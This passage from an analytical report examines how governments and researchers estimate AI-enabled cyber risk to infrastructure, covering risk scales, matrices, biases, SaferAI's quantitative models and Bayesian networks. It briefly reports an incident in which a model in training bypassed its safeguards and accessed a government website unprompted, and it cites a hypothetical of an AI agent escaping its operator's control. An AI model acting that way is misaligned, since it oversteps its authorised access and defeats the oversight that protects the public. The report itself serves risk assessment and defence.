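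The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also gives British analysts official terms for seven ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "highly unlikely" roughly 10 to 20, and "remote chance" up to about 5. Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. They add a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and how fast the situation is changing.

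Verbal probability scales are too coarse at the low end for assessing catastrophes. "Remote chance" covers both one in 20 and one in a million. A regulator who will not accept more than a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a week-long water outage cannot tell from that phrase whether the risk is acceptable.

A probability word can also disappear as a warning is passed on. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) reported in November 2026 that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028. On the official scale, "highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will not. In the headline of its own announcement, the NCSC left out the probability and described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years.

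Some official descriptions of risk give no estimate of likelihood. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Australian government's 2026 review of infrastructure risk upgraded AI from an "emerging technology risk" to a "dominant threat multiplier". The phrase does not specify what AI multiplies or by how much, and "dominant" is as hard to apply as the undefined terms "meaningful" and "significant" in companies' thresholds. Mills also reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency dealt with 20 per cent more cyber incidents in the latest financial year and issued 80 per cent more warnings, but neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

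### A chance that is both high and highly unlikely

The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, attaches numbers to the words it uses. It describes each risk with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In the electricity scenario in the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry, an attack shuts down the whole national transmission system. Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power from any cause.

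The department responsible for a risk estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once, within two years for attacks and within five for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, it considers the attackers' intent and capability and their targets' vulnerability. It then converts the percentage into a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the words that the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) uses for each score, and the labels that Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a partnership of local emergency planners, gives to the same percentage bands.

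| Score | Chance | Words in the national register | Label in Staffordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" | Very high |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely | High |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance | Medium |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance | Low |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance | Very low |

In July 2026 the UK government added a scenario to its National Risk Register in which an attacker gets into a water company's operational technology and uses destructive malware, so that the company can no longer monitor or control its systems. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the scenario's likelihood is 5 to 25 per cent, or "highly unlikely". The official guide calls the same band "High" when it discusses pandemics. Both labels are defensible, because one describes the probability and the other ranks it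 among rare events. But a minister told that the likelihood is high will probably spend more on protecting water companies than one told that the attack is highly unlikely.

The impact labels are also hard to compare with those used elsewhere. The government rates the water attack's impact as "moderate", a band that Muncaster describes as including up to 200 deaths. That upper limit is four times the 50 deaths given in OpenAI's governance framework.

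The time periods also distort comparisons. If *p* is the chance over *n* years and the risk is constant, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

A score of 4 therefore means a yearly chance of 2.5 to 13.4 per cent for a cyber attack, but only 1.0 to 5.6 per cent for a flood or pandemic. An attack and a flood with the same score can differ in yearly likelihood by a factor of more than two merely because officials assessed them over different periods, even though the government uses one scale so that planners can compare risks directly.

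### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

The register plots its scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Many organisations colour the cells and deal with the risks in the red ones first. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed such grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

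Risk matrices can mislead partly because each cell covers a wide range of likelihoods and costs. Suppose a cell contains every attack with a yearly chance of 1 to 10 per cent and a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year at one corner and 0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion a year at the opposite corner. The matrix gives the same rating to risks whose expected losses differ by a factor of 100.

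The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 9 per cent chance of losing $9 billion falls in that cell and has an expected loss of $810 million a year. An 11 per cent chance of losing $1.1 billion has an expected loss of only $121 million a year, but the matrix can rank it higher because it falls in the next likelihood band.

Cox showed that matrices can be worse than guessing when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions, which is the usual pattern for cyber attacks, since small ones are common and disasters are rare. Take a simple matrix that divides likelihood at 50 per cent a year and cost at $50 million:

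| Attack | Yearly chance | Cost | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and cheap | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| Rare and expensive | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |
| In between | 37.5% | $37.5 million | Low | $14.1 million |

The matrix gives the lowest rating to the attack with the largest expected loss, because that attack is above neither dividing line. It therefore ranks the attack below both of the others, whereas tossing a coin for each comparison would be right half the time on average. Expected loss is not the only reasonable way to rank risks, and an official who worries mainly about extreme losses might put the $60 million attack first. But the matrix is also wrong by that standard, because it gives the $60 million attack the same rating as the $15 million one.

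The British matrix has similar problems. Its top impact category has no upper limit, and the government's guide puts a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill in the same cell as a failure of the water supply.

Defenders of matrices usually argue that they help people sort and discuss a long list of risks. Placing a risk in a cell commits a department to a range, which experts from industry, charities and local government can then challenge. The poor data strengthen this argument, because an assessor whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine gains little from a finer scale.

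The defence works for risks that are far apart. If each band on a matrix covers a factor of ten, the ranges of expected loss overlap for cells a net one step apart but not for cells a net two steps apart, where a step up either axis counts as plus one and a step down as minus one. Officials can therefore use such a matrix to separate trivial risks from grave ones, but not to decide which of two neighbouring risks to spend money on. Cox points out that a matrix also leaves out the cost of reducing each risk.

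### Vivid stories and missing ones

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely but can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent and the first group's was 0.14 per cent.

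Readers may overestimate the probability of a ten-step blackout scenario because each step is convincing on its own. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that the whole sequence occurs is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. One sign of this mistake is an estimate that does not fall when the author adds another step.

Axios' *The Big One*, published in February 2026, shows how easily experts go from describing an attack to predicting one. Seven former officials and security specialists described what a major AI-enabled attack might look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year or five. If "assured" means a 95 per cent chance within five years, the yearly chance is about 45 per cent, a far stronger claim than most people would accept if they saw the number.

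Attacks that nobody has imagined cause the opposite error. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, including a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 per cent of failures to that branch. Another group saw the diagram with three major causes removed, which should have raised the figure to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes.

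A list of scenarios is probably incomplete if every entry resembles a past attack, or if the assessors have given no weight to events outside the list. In June 2026, according to Mills, an OpenAI model in training bypassed its safeguards and accessed an Australian government website, although nobody had prompted it to attack. The incident led to the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department (PM&C). The British method for scoring attacks would have been hard to apply to this event, because it starts from the intent of malicious actors and there were none. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, suggested a more dangerous version to Axios, in which a state that has broken into food or water systems loses control of its AI agent and accidentally causes an outage.

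Because vivid stories inflate estimates and missing ones deflate them, an assessor cannot correct for both by cutting every probability in half.

### Panels that disagree and scenarios that don't add up

Experts often disagree because they know different things. Of the experts Axios asked, Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, worried about attackers turning off the power and disabling the backups, while Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was particularly worried about hospitals. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or one industry. A panel whose members all held one of these views would reach a confident verdict that another panel would not share.

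People also disagree more than they realise. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. The warning sign is that people's private estimates vary widely but the final report doesn't show the spread.

The way a panel combines its estimates can determine whether a risk is judged to be within a regulator's limit. Suppose five assessors put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and the limit is 2 per cent. The median, 1 per cent, is within the limit, but the mean, about 3.3 per cent, exceeds it. A report that gives only one of these figures does not show that two of the five assessors put the risk at more than double the limit.

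Combining scenarios is even harder. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives conventional attacks on infrastructure a single score, the average of several scenarios. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that an earlier edition averaged all its cyber attacks in the same way. An average describes a typical scenario, but a minister also needs to know the chance that at least one of the scenarios will happen.

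If ten scenarios each have a 3 per cent chance of happening, their average chance is 3 per cent, a score of 3. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent, a score of 5. If all ten depend on the same flaw and always happen together, that chance is still 3 per cent, but the harm is that of ten attacks. Without knowing how the scenarios are related, an assessor can say only that the chance of at least one is between 3 and 30 per cent. A long list of scenarios that doesn't state which could occur together is a sign that nobody has worked out how they are related.

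The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found a similar weakness in British emergency plans. The committee called them largely out of date because they cover a power cut, a cyber attack or a water shortage, but not several emergencies that happen at once or trigger each other.

### Safeguards that make no difference to the score

Broad categories can also hide how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose a water company's heavy security spending cuts its two-year chance of a serious attack from 24 to 6 per cent. Its score on the British scale stays at 4. Another company cuts its chance from 5.5 to 4.5 per cent and its score falls from 4 to 3, even though it removed less than a fifth of its risk and the first company removed three quarters.

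A qualitative judgement about a safeguard fails if it would be the same whether or not the safeguard worked, or if it only records that the safeguard exists. In a joint statement on 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told company leaders that having controls was not enough and that they must be confident the controls would work in a real incident. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026) does not propose a way to measure this.

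According to Xinhua's *Australia lacks national measure of critical infrastructure resilience* (2026), a November report that the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering prepared with the security company Fortinet found that Australia had no national measure of whether essential services could withstand disruption. The report recommended recording how long outages last, how long recovery takes and how often one failure causes others. Operators can collect these figures from storms and equipment faults, without waiting for a cyber attack. They can use them to test whether manual operation shortens an outage, but not how well a safeguard keeps attackers out.

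### Verdicts that go stale

The Five Eyes statement warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The statement was a call to action and gave no data, but the models' progress on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges between April and December supported the warning.

Not all official reviews keep this pace. On its *Risk assessments* page, Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre promises a review of infrastructure risk every 12 months. Since 2025 the UK government has reassessed risks whenever the evidence changes, but its estimate of how likely an attack is still covers two years. If AI is improving quickly, an estimate can be right for the first months of that period and badly wrong for the full two years.

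Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 1 per cent in the next six months. If it stays the same, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. If it doubles every six months, the chance is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92) ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent

The score rises from 3 to 4, although both assessors agreed about the present. A judgement is probably out of date if it relies on tests of a model that others have since surpassed, or on the absence of an attack that has since happened.

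### Five checks on a verdict about water

Researchers have studied some of the possible checks in other fields, but no one seems to have published a test of any of them on verdicts about AI and infrastructure. The earlier verdict on the water utility, which reached no conclusion about a week-long regional outage, can serve as an example.

To test a panel's verdict, the regulator gives a second panel of experts the same evidence and threshold, but not the verdict, and collects each person's estimate privately before any discussion. In the usual official review, by contrast, departments fill in the likelihood and impact of each scenario, and expert groups help ensure that the assessments are consistent (guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). Experts who start from someone else's number are likely to stay near it.

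The second panel can also test whether the story is too persuasive. Half its members read the full account of how the group breaks into the utility, and the other half are asked only for the likelihood of an outage caused by an AI-assisted attack. If those who read the story give the higher estimate, the story has probably influenced them, although with only a handful of people a small gap could easily be due to chance.

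This check has the strongest evidence of the five. Comparisons like the one at the insurance company reliably reveal disagreement that people did not know they had, but they cannot show which panel is right. Two panels that rely on the same few reports can agree and both be wrong. Delphi studies extend the idea by having experts revise their estimates after seeing other people's anonymous answers.

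To test a verdict, the assessor compares the estimated damage with half the threshold, double the threshold, and the threshold divided by the number of similar attacks that could happen in the same year. If a city's water outage costs $400 million and the threshold is $1 billion, a single outage is below it. Dividing the threshold by three gives $333 million, which puts the outage above it. The verdict therefore depends on attackers succeeding in no more than two cities, and the assessor has to defend that assumption or admit it is a guess. This check does not rely on psychological experiments, because arithmetic shows whether the verdict changes. It does not help if the $400 million estimate is wrong.

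A panel can test its judgements by working backwards from the harm. For example, it assumes that a region has already been without treated water for a week and lists every way this could have happened, including some with no attacker. It then asks where AI could have contributed. GovAI's analysis of the power grid also started from the harm. For water, this approach might turn up an attack on the companies that deliver treatment chemicals, which a panel that started with the utility's office network would probably miss.

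Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in *Back to the Future* (1989), found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened, but did not test whether the additional reasons were correct. Searching for reasons this way also produces the kind of vivid story that people judge too likely, so the panel should use it to find scenarios and have people who did not write the scenarios make the estimates.

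Before new evidence arrives, the assessor writes down what would change the verdict. The verdict on the regional outage would change from "undecided" to "in" if a model kept ten simulated utilities, each defended separately, out of service for three days while staff tried to restore them. It would change to "out" if unannounced exercises showed that staff at nine out of ten utilities could restore treatment by hand within 12 hours. Checking the second condition would also require the regulator to measure manual recovery as a safeguard.

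The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* similarly ask intelligence analysts to understand the implications for an assessment if its assumptions prove wrong. The experimental evidence is indirect. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that people became less overconfident about general knowledge questions when they wrote down reasons their answers might be wrong. A committee with a stake in the verdict can still argue that the conditions have not been met, so the conditions should include numbers, and someone outside the committee should judge whether they have been met.

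The verdict should have an expiry date, and should lapse earlier if a developer releases a much more capable model. The date should depend on the assumption likely to fail first. The water verdict depends on whether the group can get a capable model without effective safeguards. The NCSC's forecast implies that such a model could be free to download as early as January 2027, so a verdict from December 2026 that relies on commercial safeguards should expire that month. If nobody has renewed it by then, the system should count as undecided, so that delay does not keep the old verdict in force.

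The case for frequent review rests partly on forecasting tournaments. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the most accurate forecasters of world events updated their predictions more often. But good forecasters may update more because they care more, so this does not prove that making a committee review its verdicts would improve them. An expiry date guarantees only that someone must sign the verdict again, which a busy official can do without reading it.

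## What quantitative models add

Quantitative risk models divide a scenario into parts, give each part a value with a margin of error, and combine the values into an estimated yearly loss. This makes a risk assessment easier to renew properly, because whoever approves it again can check each number against new evidence.

### Four numbers and their errors

Suppose that 10 groups use AI to attack a country's water utilities. Each group makes two attempts a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and a successful attack costs $1 billion. The expected loss is

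10 × 2 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $200 million a year

The chance that at least one of the 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, so most years would cost nothing, the rest would cost $1 billion or more, and none would match this average.

If each of the four values could be three times too high or too low, the earlier margin of about nine for independent errors applies. It comes from adding the squares of the errors on a logarithmic scale, where a threefold error has a size of ln 3, or about 1.10:

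√(4 × 1.10²) ≈ 2.20, and e^2.20 ≈ 9

The expected loss could therefore be anywhere from about $22 million to $1.8 billion. If all four errors went in the same direction, the factor of 81 would apply, and the range would be $2.5 million to $16.2 billion. Both ranges use the same four values and margins, but a regulator with a limit of $5 billion a year in expected loss could accept the first range and not the second.

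Errors tend to go in the same direction when they have a common cause. An expert who overestimates what AI can do, for example, will probably overestimate both how many groups try an attack and how often they succeed.

### How SaferAI's risk models work

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published risk models for nine kinds of cyber attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates the yearly loss from each attack using the same four factors as the water example. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, counts this work among the few methodological foundations the field has so far.

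Attacker levels in the table follow the RAND scale, where 1 is a hobbyist and 5 is a leading state. The last column compares the expected loss when attackers have the best AI of late 2025 with the expected loss when they have no AI.

| Level | Attack | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, then redirecting a company's invoice payments | Higher |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
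| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a larger electricity company | Higher |
| 5 | Spying on a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

SaferAI found that AI raises the risk in seven of nine scenarios and lowers it in two. It kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the proportion does not apply to cyber attacks in general, and the two decreases are more surprising than the seven increases.

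For each scenario, the modellers split the attack into steps, using the 14 categories of the ATT&CK catalogue. They included a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimated the chance of completing each step given that the attacker had completed the one before, and the computer multiplied these chances, as in the earlier three-step attack on a water utility.

The modellers then estimated baselines without AI. They used reports from police, cyber agencies and security firms, mostly from the years before attackers used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each baseline.

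To account for AI, SaferAI measured AI capability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. SaferAI describes an AI model by the hardest task it can solve. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to complete a given step of an attack with an AI that can solve every task up to a particular one. The best systems of late 2025 solved about 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The study also considered a hypothetical AI that solves everything on both.

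A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers over many rounds. Each round picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the yearly loss. The combined results show how likely different losses are. Taking every value in a round from the same expert keeps errors with a common cause together, so the simulation does not assume that one expert's optimism will cancel out another's pessimism.

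### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study, and nine took part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with a strong record in forecasting, then gave final estimates privately.

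Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The risk model for ransomware against a small company has ten factors, and each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates per round. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. SaferAI did it only for that scenario, so no panel of human experts estimated AI's effect on either attack on an electricity company.

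The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, whereas the number of attackers has no upper limit. Some experts also made apparent mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, seemingly without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

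SaferAI estimated the other eight scenarios by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. A human specialist checked the results for implausible values. When the modellers tested the simulated experts on the scenario that people had estimated, their probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. But their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Three of the four factors are quantities, so if all three were 70 per cent lower, the expected loss would be 0.3³ = 0.027 of the human experts' figure, or 37 times smaller.

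The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones. They agreed with each other more than the people did, but their opinions were not independent because one AI model played all five roles. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a more rigorous way to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

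### Two attacks on electricity companies

In one of the two infrastructure scenarios, described earlier, a state-backed team at level 4 cuts power to about a million customers during a crisis while trying not to provoke full retaliation. In the other, a similar team at the same level attacks a smaller American electricity company in this way.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7 to 9 million |
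| Yearly revenue | $1 billion to $2 billion | $20 billion to $25 billion |
| Defences | Meets the rules on paper but vulnerable in practice | Stronger but uneven |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |
| Length of outage | Hours to days | Not given |

At the earlier rate of $140 per person per day, cutting off 50,000 of the smaller company's customers would cost about $17.5 million a day, a twentieth of the figure for the larger outage. SaferAI measures all harm in dollars, so it would not separately report deaths in a hospital that lost power, and a regulator could not compare them with a limit on deaths.

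SaferAI paired the scenarios to see whether AI would let attackers move on to larger, better-defended targets, and the results are mixed. As AI improves, the number of groups attacking large companies grows faster than the number attacking small ones, but the number of successful attacks grows more slowly. The simulated experts explained that late-2025 AI could not yet help meaningfully with the sophisticated exploits needed against the larger company, but an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

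GPT-6 Astra's discoveries in browsers and operating systems have made that explanation outdated, so the setting with the hypothetical AI is probably the better guide to current models, though it also has the widest uncertainty.

The two scenarios also depend on a baseline that hardly exists, because nobody has linked a loss of power in North America to a cyber attack. If the baseline number of attacks is zero, multiplying it cannot represent the effect of AI, so the assessor has to estimate the new number directly. SaferAI acknowledges this problem for attacks that do not yet occur.

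### Why AI seemed to reduce two of the risks

The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled spies or slow them down. That is possible, but SaferAI found that the arithmetic also contributed. To estimate quantities, it uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI an attack most likely causes $5 million in damage, but could cause as little as $1 million or as much as $60 million. The average is (1 + 20 + 60) / 6 = $13.5 million. A simulated expert judges that with AI the damage would most likely be $7 million, but gives a range of only $4 million to $10 million. The average falls to (4 + 28 + 10) / 6 = $7 million, even though the expert thinks AI makes the typical attack worse. The simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. The same effect could hide part of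 an increase in the other scenarios.

Given such problems, SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions but considers the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which safeguards to look at first. To see where an increase comes from, it compares the logarithms of the changes in each factor. If AI raised the number of groups in the water example from 10 to 15 and their chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected loss would triple to $600 million. The extra groups would account for ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 37 per cent, of the increase, and the higher chance of success for the other 63 per cent. No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

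Even these comparisons are more reliable for ransomware than for electricity, because people estimated only the ransomware scenario. A ranking in the electricity scenario could reflect how the simulated experts set their ranges.

The history of nuclear power gives some reason to publish imperfect risk estimates. The first large probabilistic study of American reactors, in 1975, was heavily criticised, and the regulator rejected parts of it in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor faults. The comparison has limits because attackers, unlike reactor parts, may well adapt to better defences.

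### From a test score to a probability

The AI-related parts of these risk models all depend on experts being able to judge what a benchmark score means for a real attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested this in March 2025 on a single step of an attack. In this step, a criminal group that has already deceived an employee of a large American company must create and install malicious software. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

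The experts looked at five Cybench tasks. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the group's AI could solve and estimated the group's chance of success. They put it at 30 to 35 per cent with the AI of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with an AI that could solve the whole benchmark. If nothing else changed, the second estimate would multiply the risk of the whole attack by 1.6 to 2.6.

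The panel was very small. Eleven experts agreed to take part, seven estimated every task, and Murray and colleagues left out two who had misunderstood the question. The experts had 15 minutes per task, and some felt pressure to raise their estimates because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The most useful result is that the range was wide because two groups of experts drew different conclusions from the same tasks. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other thought the help would be small, because competition tasks are tidy and isolated while real attacks involve many connected problems. More tests of the same kind could not settle this, because the groups agreed about what the AI could do in the tests but disagreed about how much that would help real attackers. A trial comparing people attacking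 a realistic network with and without AI would provide much better evidence.

SaferAI's researchers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main weakness of their risk models. Some of their experts complained that a task had nothing to do with the step they were estimating, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The researchers are working to add evidence from cyber ranges and incident records.

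Benchmarks make assessment fast. Once experts have estimated the risk at each level of ability, an assessor can look up the estimate for a new AI model on the day its scores come out. But this stops working when models solve every task, because they all receive the same estimate, even if only one of them could take over a network like the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy.

### Asking for the total instead

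It would be simpler to give experts a full description of a new AI model and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year. The best argument for this is that experts can account for reactions that are left out when a model just multiplies estimates together. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. AI could also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

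In the water example, suppose AI doubles the chance of success to 2 per cent. With everything else fixed, the expected loss doubles to $400 million. But if the higher success rate attracts another 20 groups, the expected loss is 30 × 2 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $1.2 billion. If the utilities then improve their defences and bring the chance back to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $600 million. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and do not link the number of attackers to their success rate. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, as if there were no safeguards. An assessor could add a fifth factor for the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards.

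SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question imagine different scenarios without realising it. Some older experiments also found that people estimate better when given a question in parts. The researchers admit, though, that combining the parts may lose the accuracy gained. Including the missing reactions would require experts to estimate how strong each one is, which may be harder than answering the original questions.

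Another objection to narrow questions is that they can hide disagreement about how the parts of a model fit together, because the modellers have already decided that. Experts might agree on every part but disagree about the total. This objection seems right, and is a reason to ask experts for the total as well. Their answers would reveal any such disagreement, and their estimates of the parts would help explain it. SaferAI would like to check its risk models against direct estimates but has not had the time or money to do so.

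Direct questions make it possible to consult many more people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study in which 272 experts in 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each of a long list of AI risks would be over five years. The experts needed experience or publications in AI risk and governance, but they did not have to know about power stations or water treatment. A panel that broad can rank cyber attacks against other AI risks, but it is a poor source for estimating the chance that an attacker could keep a city's water off for a week.

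Halstead and Righetti studied computer worms using both a risk model and a survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. The model combined attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the exploits a worm needs, it would plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage. When survey respondents assumed that this ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

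Both methods gave an increase in the billions, and their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. But the survey was small, and both results may depend on the same beliefs. Despite agreement about the danger, the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

### Bayesian networks

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, which Jackson and colleagues also recommended in January 2026 for setting risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. Each node's probabilities depend on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, a computer can update the probabilities of the others.

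Their worked case is phishing. The network they sketch ends with an employee who may or may not open a malicious email, and its other nodes include how well AI writes and how well the company filters its mail. The following numbers are invented. Half of all phishing messages are convincing and half are clumsy. The filter lets through 30 per cent of the convincing ones and 10 per cent of the clumsy ones. Employees open 40 per cent of the convincing messages they receive and 10 per cent of the clumsy ones. The chance that an employee opens any given message an attacker sends is

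0.5 × 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.065, or 6.5 per cent

If tests show that a new AI model makes 90 per cent of messages convincing, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.109, or 10.9 per cent. The company can use the network to compare two responses. A filter that lets through half as many convincing messages would lower the figure to 5.5 per cent. Training that reduces the share of convincing messages employees open from 40 to 30 per cent would lower it only to 8.2 per cent.

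Investigators can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. With the original numbers, if they know that an employee opened a malicious email, the probability that the email was convincing is 0.060 / 0.065 = 92 per cent.

Researchers can also test parts of such a network experimentally. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written automatically. The click rate was about the same for messages written by human experts and 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. The same study also provides evidence on defence, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms.

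Where data are scarce, as for the later steps of an attack on infrastructure, an assessor can base a Bayesian network's initial estimates on expert judgement, weighted as if it were a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts the chance of crossing from a utility's office network to its control systems at 10 per cent, and the assessor counts this as 2 successes in 20 trials. If testers then cross at 9 of 30 utilities, the updated estimate is (2 + 9) / (20 + 30) = 22 per cent. The choice of 20 trials is also a judgement. With a weight of 200 trials, the same evidence would move the estimate only to (20 + 9) / (200 + 30), or about 13 per cent.

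Engineers have used Bayesian networks to study how a fault in one part of an industrial plant can spread to others, much as a failure can spread through infrastructure. For AI, however, Jackson and colleagues found no standard way to turn evaluation results into probabilities, and their own networks are only small illustrations. They suggest checking whether a network predicts new incidents from earlier data alone. Researchers could test SaferAI's risk models this way by comparing their estimates with the attacks of 2026, although the missing data on failed attempts would make a fair comparison difficult.

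### When the extra work changes a decision

Regulators can use broad scenarios to sort the clear cases first, then use quantitative models for the rest. For example, if a regulator had 300 AI tools to assess, broad scenarios might show that 280 were clearly below its threshold and 12 clearly above, leaving eight to model. At SaferAI's figures of $10,000 and eight weeks per scenario, modelling those eight would cost $80,000 and take 64 weeks if the same experts worked on one at a time. Modelling all 300 in the same way would cost $3 million and take 46 years.

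Quantitative estimates for the 12 tools above the threshold are useful only if the regulator has to decide how much to spend on protection, because that amount depends on how likely the harm is.

In the water example, how precise the estimate must be depends on the safeguard's cost. Suppose a safeguard would halve the attackers' chance of success. It would save $100 million a year at the central estimate, but with independent threefold errors it could save from $11 million to $900 million. The government should buy it if it cost $5 million a year but not if it cost $1 billion, at least on financial grounds, and more research would change neither decision. If it cost $40 million a year, the savings could be more or less than the cost, so a better estimate could change the decision.

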